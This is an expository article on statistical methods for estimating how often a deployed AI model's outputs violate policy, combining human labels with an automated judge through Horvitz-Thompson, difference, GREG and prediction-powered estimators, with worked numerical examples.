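# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs from human labels and an automated judge

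## What rate is being estimated, and from what sample?

AI developers write policies on what their models must not produce, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. Every model sometimes produces outputs that break its policy. The share of outputs that do, which safety teams call the prevalence of violations, helps a developer judge whether a safeguard works and whether a new release breaks the policy more often than the last.

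This share is hard to measure because a deployed model can produce so many outputs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Human labellers, who read an output and decide whether it violates the policy, are expensive and may get through only a few thousand. An automated judge, usually a second language model with the policy in its prompt, can cheaply score every output, giving the developer millions of scores, but it makes errors of its own.

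Survey statisticians have combined these two kinds of data for decades, using the generalised regression (GREG) estimator. Mozer shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that machine-learning researchers more recently arrived at the same formula, which they call prediction-powered inference. Before using it, a developer has to decide which rate to estimate and how to choose the outputs that people will label.

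### The log and the unit of counting

The log is the fixed, finite set of outputs whose violation rate the developer wants to know, such as every reply that one model gave in one product in October. Statisticians call such a set a finite population. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give Canadian households as an example. A log of replies also qualifies, because someone could in principle review every reply and count the violations.

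The rate depends on whether we count replies or conversations. For example, a sample might have 100 conversations of ten replies each, with five violating replies among the thousand. The rate per reply (or turn) is 0.5% regardless of which conversations contain the violations. The rate per conversation is 5% if the five replies are in different conversations, but 1% if one user elicited all five in a single conversation.

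Real rates depend just as much on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, against 0.01% of messages. These rates describe distress in the conversation rather than violations by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. For suicide, the same page gives 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. Those two figures are harder to compare because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

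Social media platforms usually measure violating content as a share of views. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines prevalence as the share of content views that were of violating content, on the assumption that harm is proportional to viewing. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, divide the views of violating items by the views of all items. Suppose one post in 1,000 violates the policy and gets 1,000 views, while every other post gets one. Then 0.1% of posts violate the policy, but they receive about half of all views. In a private chat a reply normally has one reader, so weighting by views changes little unless users publish what the model wrote.

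The right unit depends on how the rate will be used. A rate per user measures how many people encountered a violation, but it is a poor way to compare two releases because it rises when people chat more, even if the model is no worse. A rate per reply avoids that problem but does not show whether the violations reached many people or a few. From here on, the unit is a single reply.

### The true rate, the human-label rate and the judge rate

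Number the outputs in the log from 1 to N. For output i, let tᵢ be 1 if it violates the policy on a correct reading and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be the label, again 1 or 0, that the labellers would give it, and let jᵢ be 1 if the judge flags it. The judge may work with a finer score sᵢ, such as 0.83, and flag whatever passes a threshold. Averaging over the whole log gives three rates:

- T = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, the true rate
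- H = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N, the human-label rate
- J = (j₁ + … + j_N) / N, the judge rate

The developer can compute J exactly because the judge has scored the whole log. H also has an exact value, but finding it would mean paying people to read the whole log, so the developer estimates it from a labelled sample. Nobody observes T except through someone's reading of the policy, so calling an estimate of H "the violation rate" assumes that H and T are close.

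H and T can diverge. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, H rose by about half, while T could have stayed the same.

When violations are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make the measured rate much higher than the true rate. Let T be the true violation rate and H the rate measured from human labels. If r is the labellers' recall, the share of violations they catch, and f is their false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs they mark as violating, then H = rT + f(1 − T). Dobi and colleagues use this relation for a language model that labels outputs, and it holds equally for people. With the judge's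 r and f, the same formula gives J, the rate measured by the judge. If the true rate is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

H also depends on the labelling procedure. When OpenAI had clinicians rate model responses to sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so the same log could have a different H depending on which clinician labelled it. Meta describes a way to make labels more consistent, in which two people may review a sampled item and a third breaks ties. A rule of that kind belongs in the definition of hᵢ. Even with such a rule, T may not be precisely defined, because a policy that experts disagree about this often may not have one correct reading for every output.

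Some published figures estimate J rather than H. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade OpenAI's production conversations for misbehaviour. They describe their rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect.

### Probability sampling

Labellers can read only part of the log, and how well their labels estimate the rate of harmful outputs depends on how that part is chosen. Outputs that users complained about are a poor sample. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users never report content they went looking for, and at Pinterest prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

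A probability sample uses a random mechanism to select outputs, and every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, πᵢ. In a simple random sample of n outputs from N, all samples of size n are equally likely, so every output has πᵢ = n/N. With 3,000 labels for 3 million outputs, πᵢ is 1 in 1,000, and each labelled output represents 1,000 outputs in the log.

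The selection probabilities need not be equal. A developer may want labellers to see more of the outputs that the judge rates as suspicious. The probabilities can also be unequal unintentionally. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations uniformly and then took one message from each. With this method, a message in a forty-message conversation is one-twentieth as likely to be selected as a message in a two-message conversation. A plain average over the sample therefore gives long conversations too little weight when estimating a per-message rate.

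The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, corrects for unequal chances by dividing each label by its inclusion probability:

Ĥ = (1/N) × the sum, over the labelled sample, of hᵢ/πᵢ

For example, suppose the log consists of four outputs, A, B, C and D, and labellers would mark A and D as violating, so H is 0.5. The judge gives A a high score and the other three low scores, so it misses D. The developer can get only two outputs labelled and chooses the pair at random, favouring A. Each pair that contains A has a 4/15 chance of being the sample, and each pair without A has a 1/15 chance. A is therefore sampled with probability 12/15, or 0.8, and B, C and D each with probability 6/15, or 0.4. A adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 violations to the estimated total if it is sampled, and D adds 1/0.4 = 2.5 if it is sampled.

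| Pair drawn | Chance | Plain share violating | Horvitz-Thompson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4/15 | 0.5 | 1.25 / 4 = 0.3125 |
| A, C | 4/15 | 0.5 | 1.25 / 4 = 0.3125 |
| A, D | 4/15 | 1 | (1.25 + 2.5) / 4 = 0.9375 |
| B, C | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| B, D | 1/15 | 0.5 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 |
| C, D | 1/15 | 0.5 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 |
| Average over all draws | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The plain share is too high on average because the plan gives a violating output a higher chance of selection. The weighted estimate averages exactly 0.5, so it is design-unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all the samples the plan could have drawn. This guarantee is modest because none of the six pairs gives an estimate of 0.5, and the developer sees only one pair.

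In general, if output i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, it contributes hᵢ/πᵢ to the estimated total when sampled. Its expected contribution is therefore πᵢ × hᵢ/πᵢ = hᵢ, and the expected contributions add up to the number of violations in the log. This requires every πᵢ to be above zero, but it doesn't require a good judge or any theory of which outputs violate.

An estimator is design-consistent if, along a sequence of ever larger populations with ever larger samples, the probability that it misses the true value by more than any chosen margin shrinks to zero. *Model-assisted estimation in high-dimensional settings for survey data* (Dagdoug, Goga and Haziza, 2020) follows the usual approach of imagining such a sequence. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is design-consistent under mild conditions. One is that inclusion probabilities stay away from zero, because an output with a one-in-a-million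 chance of being drawn would count as a million outputs if it were drawn.

An estimator can be design-unbiased without being consistent, and the reverse is also possible. Labeling one output drawn at random and reporting either 0% or 100% is design-unbiased, but the estimate never converges, however large the log is. The GREG estimator is consistent but has a slight bias in finite samples, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

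### Last month's log or next month's traffic

All of this is design-based inference, in which the log and its unknown labels are fixed and only the selection of the sample is random. Superpopulation inference treats the log as a random sample from a hypothetical endless stream of outputs and estimates the violation rate of that stream. Mozer notes that the point estimate has the same formula in both cases, but the confidence interval covers a different quantity.

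The intervals for the log and the stream differ noticeably only when the labelled sample is a large share of the log. Suppose labellers find 30 violations in a simple random sample of 3,000 from a log of 3 million. The estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.64% to 1.36%. The estimate for the stream has a second source of error, because even a fully labelled log would be only a sample of the stream. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) separates the variance due to the draw from the variance due to the data-generating process and adds the two. Here the second source raises the standard error by only about 0.05% of its value. With 3,000 labels out of 5,000 outputs, however, the standard error for the log is 37% smaller than the one for the stream, because most of the log has been labelled.

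The larger difficulty is that the calculation assumes the stream does not change. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study estimates how many units in a given list belong to some class, as when a buyer wants a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study guides changes to a process to improve its future product, as in trials of wheat varieties. A report on last month's log is enumerative, and design-based inference suits it because the random draw supports the claim without any assumption about how users behave. A forecast for next month is analytic. It needs the superpopulation view and a reason to think that next month's users, prompts and model settings will resemble last month's.

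Across OpenAI's GPT-5-series releases, Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, confound this comparison, so not all of the variation reflects changing users. Whatever the cause, the interval of 0.64% to 1.36% accounts for random sampling error but not for drift, so more labels from the same month would narrow it without making the forecast more reliable.

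### Gaps in the sampling frame

The sampling frame, the list from which the developer draws, usually leaves out some of what the model produced. Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT use excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and business, enterprise and education plans. Meta's prevalence figures cover surfaces with more than 90% of views and exclude private messages. Williams and colleagues call their estimates most representative of the filtered traffic they sampled. There are good reasons for such exclusions, above all privacy, but the missing traffic is unlikely to be a random sample of the whole. Banned accounts, in particular, probably contain a disproportionate share of violations.

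An output outside the frame has an inclusion probability of zero, so the Horvitz-Thompson argument fails for it. In the earlier example with four outputs, D might come from a user who opted out. Labellers could then read A, B and C and find one violation. The rate for the whole log is 1/4 if D is harmless and 2/4 if it is not. The labels are the same in both cases, so any formula applied to them gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case.

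Without further assumptions, the sample can only give a range for the rate in the whole log. If the frame covers 90% of the log and the rate inside it is 0.1%, the rate for the whole log lies between 0.09% (no violations outside the frame) and 10.09% (nothing but violations outside it). A developer can narrow this range by assuming that excluded users resemble included ones from the same country or on the same plan. That may be sensible, but the sample provides no evidence for it. Even where the judge is permitted to score the excluded outputs, the estimate for them depends on the judge alone, because there are no human labels to check it against. The honest approach is to report the rate for the frame and state what the frame omits.

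Developers create some gaps themselves. Dagdoug and Haziza mention cut-off sampling, in which a survey deliberately skips units below a threshold. A safety team does the same when it sends labellers only the outputs that the judge has flagged. Every unflagged output then has an inclusion probability of zero, so the team can learn from the labels how many flags were right, but not how many violations the judge missed. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues also sample content with high risk scores more heavily, but they add a small constant to the score in each sampling weight so that every item in the frame has some chance of selection.

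## How does the estimator combine judge scores with human labels?

The difference estimator and the generalized regression (GREG) estimator use the judge's scores for the whole log to adjust the rate of harmful outputs that labellers find in the sample.

Suppose the log has 1,000,000 outputs and the judge, which answers only yes or no, flags 27,800 of them (2.78%). The developer draws a simple random sample of 2,000 outputs. Labellers find 24 violations, 19 of which the judge had flagged. The judge had also flagged 40 outputs in the sample that the labellers consider harmless.

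| | Violating | Harmless | Total in sample | Total in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 40 | 59 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,936 | 1,941 | 972,200 |
| All | 24 | 1,976 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

From the labels alone, the estimated human-label rate is 24/2,000, or 1.20%. But the judge flagged 59 of the 2,000 sampled outputs, or 2.95%, compared with 2.78% of the log, so the sample happened to include too many flagged outputs. Flagged outputs violate the policy much more often than unflagged ones, so the sample probably included too many violations as well, and a better estimate should be a little below 1.20%.

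### The difference estimator

The difference estimator adds the mean residual in the labelled sample to the mean judge score over the log. For a simple random sample of n outputs from a log of N, it is

Ĥ_diff = (1/N) × (the sum of sᵢ over the log) + (1/n) × (the sum of hᵢ − sᵢ over the labelled sample)

With a yes/no judge, the score sᵢ is 1 if the judge flags output i and 0 otherwise, so the mean score is the judge rate of 2.78%, which has no sampling error. The residual hᵢ − sᵢ is +1 for a violation the judge missed, −1 for a harmless output it flagged, and 0 where the judge and the labeller agree. With 5 misses and 40 false alarms, the mean residual is (5 − 40)/2,000, or −1.75 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 2.78% − 1.75% = 1.03%.

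Rearranging the terms gives the same number from a different starting point:

Ĥ_diff = mean label in the sample + (mean score in the log − mean score in the sample)

Here that is 1.20% + (2.78% − 2.95%) = 1.03%. The first version uses the labels to correct the judge's rate, while the second uses the judge's scores to correct for chance differences between the labelled sample and the full set of outputs.

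Scoring the whole log may cost too much if the judge is a large model. The developer can then run the judge on a large random sample, say 100,000 outputs, and use the sample's mean score in place of the log's. This mean has its own sampling error, which the developer must add to the error from the labels. Survey researchers often have to use a sample in the same way. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predict Americans' answers to questions about health and opinions, and average the predictions over about three million records from the American Community Survey, which is itself a sample.

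### The GREG estimator

The difference estimator can adjust too much. A random sample of 2,000 outputs from this log contains 55.6 flagged outputs on average, and this sample contains 59, which is 3.4 extra. The estimator subtracts one violation for each extra flag, lowering the count from 24 to 20.6. But the labellers agreed with only 19 of the 59 flags, so the 3.4 extra flags probably added only about one extra violation.

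The GREG estimator multiplies the adjustment by a slope, b, which the developer estimates from the labelled sample:

Ĥ_GREG = mean label in the sample + b × (mean score in the log − mean score in the sample)

The slope comes from an ordinary least-squares regression of the human label on the judge's score. It equals the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. When the judge answers yes or no, this reduces to the violation rate among flagged outputs minus the rate among unflagged ones:

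b = 19/59 − 5/1,941 = 0.322 − 0.003 ≈ 0.32

The GREG estimate is 1.20% − 0.32 × 0.17%, or about 1.15%. This is equivalent to subtracting 1.1 violations, rather than 3.4, from the sample's 24.

A slope of 1 would give the difference estimator, and a slope of 0 would leave out the judge's scores. The regression also converts the scores to the scale of the labels. Without this conversion, if the judge rates harm from 1 to 10, subtracting its raw score from a 0-or-1 label produces large and meaningless residuals. The regression would also work with a judge that gives violations lower scores than harmless outputs, because the slope would then be negative.

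The slope matters in this example because the difference estimator is noisier than an estimate from the labels alone. Its sampling error comes from the 45 outputs on which the judge and the labellers disagree, while the error of the labels-only estimate comes from the 24 violations.

GREG also has a version that starts from the judge. The regression gives each output a predicted value, pᵢ = a + b × sᵢ, where a is the intercept. For a simple random sample,

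Ĥ_GREG = (1/N) × (the sum of pᵢ over the log) + (1/n) × (the sum of hᵢ − pᵢ over the labelled sample)

This is the difference estimator with the predicted value in place of the raw score. The regression line is the working model. In *The Weighted Residual Technique for Estimating the Variance*, Särndal, Swensson and Wretman (1988) require only that the model describe the data fairly well, not that it generated them. They also point out that least squares with an intercept makes the residuals in the sample add up to zero, so the second part of the formula is zero and the estimate is the mean predicted value over the log.

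The same formula works with several predictors at once. A developer could regress the labels on two judges' scores, the language of the conversation and the length of the reply, as long as the developer knows the total of each variable over the log.

### Unequal inclusion probabilities

When some outputs have a higher chance of selection than others, each sampled residual has to count in inverse proportion to its inclusion probability, just as each label does in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The two estimators become

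Ĥ_diff = (1/N) × [the sum of sᵢ over the log + the sum of (hᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled sample]

Ĥ_GREG = (1/N) × [the sum of pᵢ over the log + the sum of (hᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled sample]

The sum over the log needs no weights because it covers every output. With equal probabilities, πᵢ = n/N, both formulas reduce to the ones above. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that the weighted correction is exactly design-unbiased when the inclusion probabilities are known. That applies to the difference estimator, whose scores do not depend on which outputs the labellers read. GREG is slightly biased because its predicted values depend on the sample.

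The regression behind GREG needs weights as well. Let s̃ and h̃ be the mean score and mean label in the sample, with each output weighted by 1/πᵢ. The slope is then

b = [the sum of (sᵢ − s̃)(hᵢ − h̃)/πᵢ] ÷ [the sum of (sᵢ − s̃)²/πᵢ]

with both sums over the labelled sample. This estimates the slope that the developer would get by regressing labels on scores in the whole log. Hidiroglou, Kim and Nambeu (2016), in *A note on regression estimation with unknown population size*, compare it with an "optimal" slope that minimises the variance of the estimate for the sampling plan in use. To compute the optimal slope, the developer needs the chance that each pair of outputs enters the sample together, which can be hard to work out, so the simpler slope is often more convenient.

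Suppose the developer draws a second sample from the same log, selecting each output independently with a 2% chance if the judge flagged it and a 0.15% chance if it did not. Each sampled output represents 50 outputs in the log if it was flagged and about 667 if it was not. Say the sample contains 580 flagged outputs, including 187 violations, and 1,440 unflagged outputs, including 4 violations.

In this sample, 191 of 2,020 outputs (9.5%) are violations, which is far too high as an estimate for the log because the sampling plan overrepresents flagged outputs. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of violations in the log is 187 × 50 + 4 × 667, or about 12,017, a rate of 1.20%. The difference estimator starts with the judge's 27,800 flags, adds 4 × 667 for the misses and subtracts 393 × 50 for the false alarms, which gives about 10,817 violations, or 1.08%. GREG uses the weighted slope,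 again about 0.32, and gives 1.17%.

As before, the adjustment arises because the 580 flagged outputs in the sample represent 29,000 in the log, 1,200 more than the judge flagged. GREG also corrects for the sample size, which was left to chance. The weights of all 2,020 outputs add up to 989,000 rather than a million, and the intercept in the regression compensates for the shortfall.

### GREG with a yes/no judge is post-stratification

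A yes/no judge sorts outputs into only two groups, so the regression line passes exactly through the violation rate of each. In the first sample of 2,000, the predicted value is 19/59 (32.2%) for every flagged output and 5/1,941 (0.26%) for every unflagged one. The GREG estimate, as the mean predicted value over the log, is therefore

0.0278 × 19/59 + 0.9722 × 5/1,941 = 0.895% + 0.250% ≈ 1.15%

Survey statisticians call this calculation post-stratification. They sort a sample into groups after drawing it, estimate the rate in each group, and weight each rate by the group's known share of the population. National surveys do this with age groups or regions whose sizes are known from a census.

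This version is probably the easiest for a safety team to explain and check, and it shows where the estimate comes from. The five violations that the judge missed account for 0.25 of the 1.15 percentage points, more than a fifth. Each represents about 500 violations in the log, so if the labellers had found one more or one fewer, the estimate would have changed by 0.05 points.

If the judge gives finer scores, the developer can use more groups. For example, they could divide scores between 0 and 1 into five bands and estimate a violation rate in each. Bands can capture a rate that stays near zero up to a score of 0.8 and then jumps, whereas a straight line must rise by the same amount for each step in the score. But every band needs enough labelled outputs to estimate its rate.

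Deville and Särndal (1990) point out in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* that the estimate does not exist if a band has no labelled outputs. This can happen even with two groups. If the judge flagged 0.05% of a log, a random sample of 2,000 would contain no flagged output about 37% of the time, and GREG could not estimate a slope. The developer would then have to merge the groups or use the difference estimator, which has no parameters to fit.

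The working model can also be a curve. The general method in *Discussion of the 2022 Hansen Lecture* (Breidt, 2023) is to fit any model to the labelled sample, add up its predictions over the population, and add the weighted residuals. For a yes/no label, logistic regression is a natural choice because it keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. A linear model requires only the total of the judge's scores over the log, but a logistic model requires the score of every output, because its average prediction depends on how the scores are spread out.

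### GREG as a reweighting of the sample

The developer can reach the same estimate by adjusting weights rather than predictions. In the simple random sample, every labelled output starts with a weight of 500, because 2,000 outputs represent a million. The sample has 59 flagged outputs, which represent 59 × 500 = 29,500 at those weights, but the log contains 27,800.

To remove the discrepancy, the developer lowers the weight of each flagged output to 27,800/59, or 471.2, and raises the weight of each unflagged output to 972,200/1,941, or 500.9. The weighted sample now has the right number of outputs in each group. The estimated number of violations is 19 × 471.2 + 5 × 500.9, or about 11,457. This is 1.15% of all outputs, which matches the GREG estimate.

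Deville and Särndal call this calibration, and they show that it works for GREG in general. Let dᵢ = 1/πᵢ be the original weight of output i. They look for new weights wᵢ that stay as close as possible to the original ones, which means minimising

the sum of (wᵢ − dᵢ)²/dᵢ over the labelled sample

while meeting two conditions: the new weights must add up to N, and the weighted total of the judge's scores in the sample must equal the actual total in the log. The weights that solve this problem give exactly the GREG estimate. Squared distance is only one way to measure closeness, and Deville and Särndal also consider others. In large samples the choice matters little, because all of the resulting estimators behave like GREG, and with a yes/no judge they all give the same weights.

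With finer scores, using squared distance can make some weights negative, which could happen if the sample contained far too many outputs with very high scores. A labelled violation with a negative weight would lower the estimated violation rate, which makes no sense. Some alternative distance measures guarantee positive weights, and others let the developer limit how far each weight may move.

The weights depend on the scores but not on the labels, so the developer can reuse them for any other question the labellers answered. Suppose the labellers also marked 8 of the 24 violations as severe, and the judge had flagged 7 of those. The estimated number of severe violations in the log is 7 × 471.2 + 1 × 500.9, or about 3,800, a rate of 0.38%. Reusing weights is useful to statistical agencies because, as Breidt notes, one survey often has hundreds of variables. The new weights help most with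 questions whose answers are related to the judge's score, so a judge for weapons instructions would probably do little to improve an estimate of medical misinformation.

The difference estimator, by contrast, makes the same adjustment whatever the labellers find. If they had found no violations in the first sample, it would still have subtracted 0.17 percentage points and given a rate of −0.17%, whereas GREG would have given zero.

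### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Several of these methods are older than the theory that connects them. Statisticians were already using post-stratification and simple regression adjustments when Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published a general treatment, *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation for finite populations* (*Biometrika*, 1976).

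*An Interview with the Authors of the Book Model Assisted Survey Sampling* (Kott, Swensson and colleagues, 2005) describes the origins of this approach. The classic textbooks of the 1950s concentrated on how to draw a sample, and each sampling method came with its own estimator. Around 1970, Ken Brewer and Richard Royall proposed basing inference on a statistical model of the population instead of on the random draw. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman combined the two approaches by using a model to make predictions while still relying on the random draw to justify the estimate.

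*Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, a textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman (1992), made the approach standard. The book describes its procedures as "model assisted" but not "model dependent", because a wrong model makes the estimate less precise without undermining its basic properties. The acronym GREG came from Statistics Canada, where staff began using it around 1991 while building estimation software.

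Machine-learning researchers arrived at the formula while seeking valid confidence intervals for scientists who had begun to use predictions in place of measurements, such as predicted protein structures in place of laboratory ones. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) average a model's predictions over a large unlabelled dataset, then correct the result using the mean prediction error in a small labelled one, which they call the "rectifier". For a mean or a rate, this is the difference estimator. Mozer argues that papers on prediction-powered inference have not fully credited earlier work on that estimator, although the 2023 paper does say that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

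Later that year, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a tuning parameter, λ, that multiplies the adjustment. This parameter is meant to fix the problem in the million-output example, where an inaccurate judge makes the estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone. According to Mozer, λ is the regression slope, which makes PPI++ the GREG estimator with a single predictor.

PPI++ and GREG match very closely but not exactly in a finite sample. PPI++ treats the labelled and unlabelled outputs as separate datasets, and its formula for λ corrects for this with an extra factor of 1 + n/N, where N counts only the unlabelled outputs. The two methods still differ because PPI++ divides the covariance by the variance of the scores in all the data, while GREG uses the variance in the labelled sample. In the million-output example, λ is 0.338 and the GREG slope is 0.319, but the resulting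 estimates of 1.142% and 1.146% are too close to change a developer's decision.

Some versions of prediction-powered inference average the predictions over every output, and others average only over the unlabelled ones. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, find that the choice has a negligible effect when the labelled outputs are a small random sample of all outputs. Here the choice would change the difference estimate by about 0.0003 percentage points.

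### What the newer work added

Breidt lists survey estimators based on neural networks from 2005, regression trees from 2011 and, more recently, random forests, so the *PPI++* paper is wrong that survey methods do not use machine learning. Its claim that they are limited to simple quantities has more support. Mozer, who otherwise stresses how much the survey literature had already done, credits prediction-powered inference with extending the method well beyond means and totals.

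The extension uses the same addition and subtraction. Suppose a developer wants to know how the odds of a violation change with conversation length, and would normally fit a logistic regression to human labels. Fitting a regression means choosing the coefficients that minimise a measure of error, called the loss. The developer can compute the average loss over the log using the judge's verdicts as labels. They then correct it using the labelled sample, by adding the average loss with human labels and subtracting the average loss with the judge's verdicts. Minimising this corrected loss gives coefficients that account for the judge's mistakes. The same method works for medians and other quantiles, such as the median severity score that labellers would assign.

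In the original version of PPI, the analyst often had to test every candidate value of the coefficients on a grid, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ instead calculates the estimate and its margin of error directly. Mozer also mentions cross-prediction, which splits the data when the same labels are used both to train the judge and to correct it, and software that is easier to use than the scattered packages for survey sampling. These additions change little when a developer wants a single rate from a log, and in that case post-stratification in a spreadsheet gives the same answer as GREG.

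They matter more when the developer wants many rates from few labels, such as a separate rate for each of 50 languages. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) proposes using labels from all the tasks to learn how to rescale the AI's predictions, then fitting a slope within each task from that task's own labels, which corresponds to an ordinary GREG estimator. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with small regions. One of their solutions is to use a model fitted to other regions, which usually reduces the variance but can bias the estimate if the model is wrong.

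## Why does a poor judge leave the estimate unbiased, and when does that fail?

The difference estimator is right on average even if the judge is useless, because the labelled sample measures the judge's errors and the formula subtracts them. This holds only if the judge's scores don't depend on which outputs the labellers read and the developer knows each output's chance of selection.

### The proof for a fixed judge

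Let Iᵢ be 1 if the sampling plan draws output i and 0 if it does not. The difference estimator is then

Ĥ_diff = (1/N) × the sum, over the whole log, of [sᵢ + Iᵢ(hᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ]

The scores, labels and inclusion probabilities are fixed, and only Iᵢ varies between draws. The average of Iᵢ over all possible draws is πᵢ. Replacing Iᵢ with πᵢ turns each term into sᵢ + (hᵢ − sᵢ) = hᵢ, so the average estimate is the mean of hᵢ over the log, which is the human-label rate H. The judge's scores cancel, but any mistakes the labellers made remain in H.

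A standard language model with a prompt written before labelling began gives fixed scores. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, where the estimator is exactly design-unbiased with a pre-trained model but not with one fitted to the sample.

The proof should hold even for very bad judges, such as the two in this example. The log has a million outputs, and labellers would mark 12,000 of them as violating, so H is 1.2%. One judge flags each output at random with probability 50%. The other is always wrong, flagging every harmless output and no violations.

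| Judge | Judge rate | Average residual (points) | Average estimate | Standard error with 2,000 labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | – | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Coin toss | 50% | −48.8 | 1.2% | 1.14 |
| Always wrong | 98.8% | −97.6 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

The estimate is right on average with either judge, but a single estimate based on the coin toss could easily be 0% or 2.4%. GREG mostly avoids this problem by adjusting the slope it applies to the judge's labels. The slope is close to zero for the coin toss, so those labels have little effect. It is −1 for the judge that is always wrong, which reverses its labels and makes them as useful as a perfect judge's.

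### Why GREG is only approximately unbiased

GREG adjusts the sample's violation rate by b × (mean score in the log − mean score in the sample). If b were a fixed number, this adjustment would average zero, because the sample's mean score equals the log's mean score on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the PPI++ estimate is unbiased for any tuning weight independent of the human labels.

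But GREG calculates b from those labels. Suppose that samples with unusually many high scores also tend to produce steep slopes. The downward adjustments then use larger slopes than the upward ones, and the estimate is slightly too low on average. In a simple random sample from a large log, the main part of the bias is

bias ≈ −(1/n) × [the mean of eᵢ(sᵢ − S̄)² over the log] ÷ [the variance of the scores over the log]

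Here S̄ is the mean score in the log, and eᵢ is the residual from a regression line fitted to the whole log. The bias disappears if the line matches the average label at every score. The line always matches with a yes/no judge, so GREG is exactly unbiased over all simple random samples that contain both flagged and unflagged outputs.

A judge with more than two possible scores can bias the estimate. Suppose it gives 95% of outputs a score of 0, 4% a score of 0.5 and 1% a score of 1, and the violation rates in these groups are 0.2%, 5% and 80%. A straight line fitted to these rates is too high at 0.5 and too low at 1. With 2,000 labels, the bias is about −0.005 percentage points and the standard error is 0.2 points. With 200 labels, they are about −0.05 and 0.6 points. The bias shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bias matters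 less as the number of labels grows.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact bias of a version of PPI++ that divides by the variance of the scores in the whole log instead of the sample. This version is biased even with a yes/no judge, by b(2J − 1)/n. With a slope b of 0.32, a judge rate J of 2.78% and n = 2,000 labels, the bias is −0.015 percentage points. The paper also reports that confidence intervals can miss the right value too often, because the usual standard error treats the estimated slope as if it were known. In a test on protein-structure data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the right value only 87% of the time.

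The same kind of bias occurs in medical trials and other randomised experiments when researchers adjust results by regression. *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) identifies a bias term of order 1/n in that setting too. Adding predictors makes the problem worse. Dagdoug and colleagues prove a bound on GREG's average error that grows in proportion to the number of predictors divided by √n, so with 2,000 labels, a regression on 40 predictors has a much weaker guarantee than one on a single judge score.

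Recent papers sometimes fail to distinguish exactly unbiased estimators from approximately unbiased ones. Mozer, for example, describes both the difference estimator and GREG as unbiased whether or not the model is right, which is exactly true of the difference estimator but only approximately true of GREG. With thousands of labels and one judge, GREG's bias is too small to matter, but it could matter in a breakdown by language with 50 labels per language.

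### Estimators that remove the bias exactly

The easiest way to remove the bias is to take the slope from last month's labels. The slope is then fixed before this month's draw, so the proof applies. If the slope is out of date, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, offer a method that needs only the current sample. Suppose the developer has labelled a simple random sample of 2,000 outputs from the log of a million:

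1. Choose 1,000 of the labelled outputs at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Count the violations in those 1,000 directly, since their labels are known.
3. Estimate the violations in the other 999,000 outputs with the difference estimator, using the fitted regression as the judge and the remaining 1,000 labels for the correction. Each of these labels represents 999 outputs.
4. Add the two numbers and divide by a million.

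Once the first 1,000 outputs are set aside, the regression is fixed and the other 1,000 are a simple random sample from the rest of the log. The proof therefore applies to step 3, and step 2 has no error.

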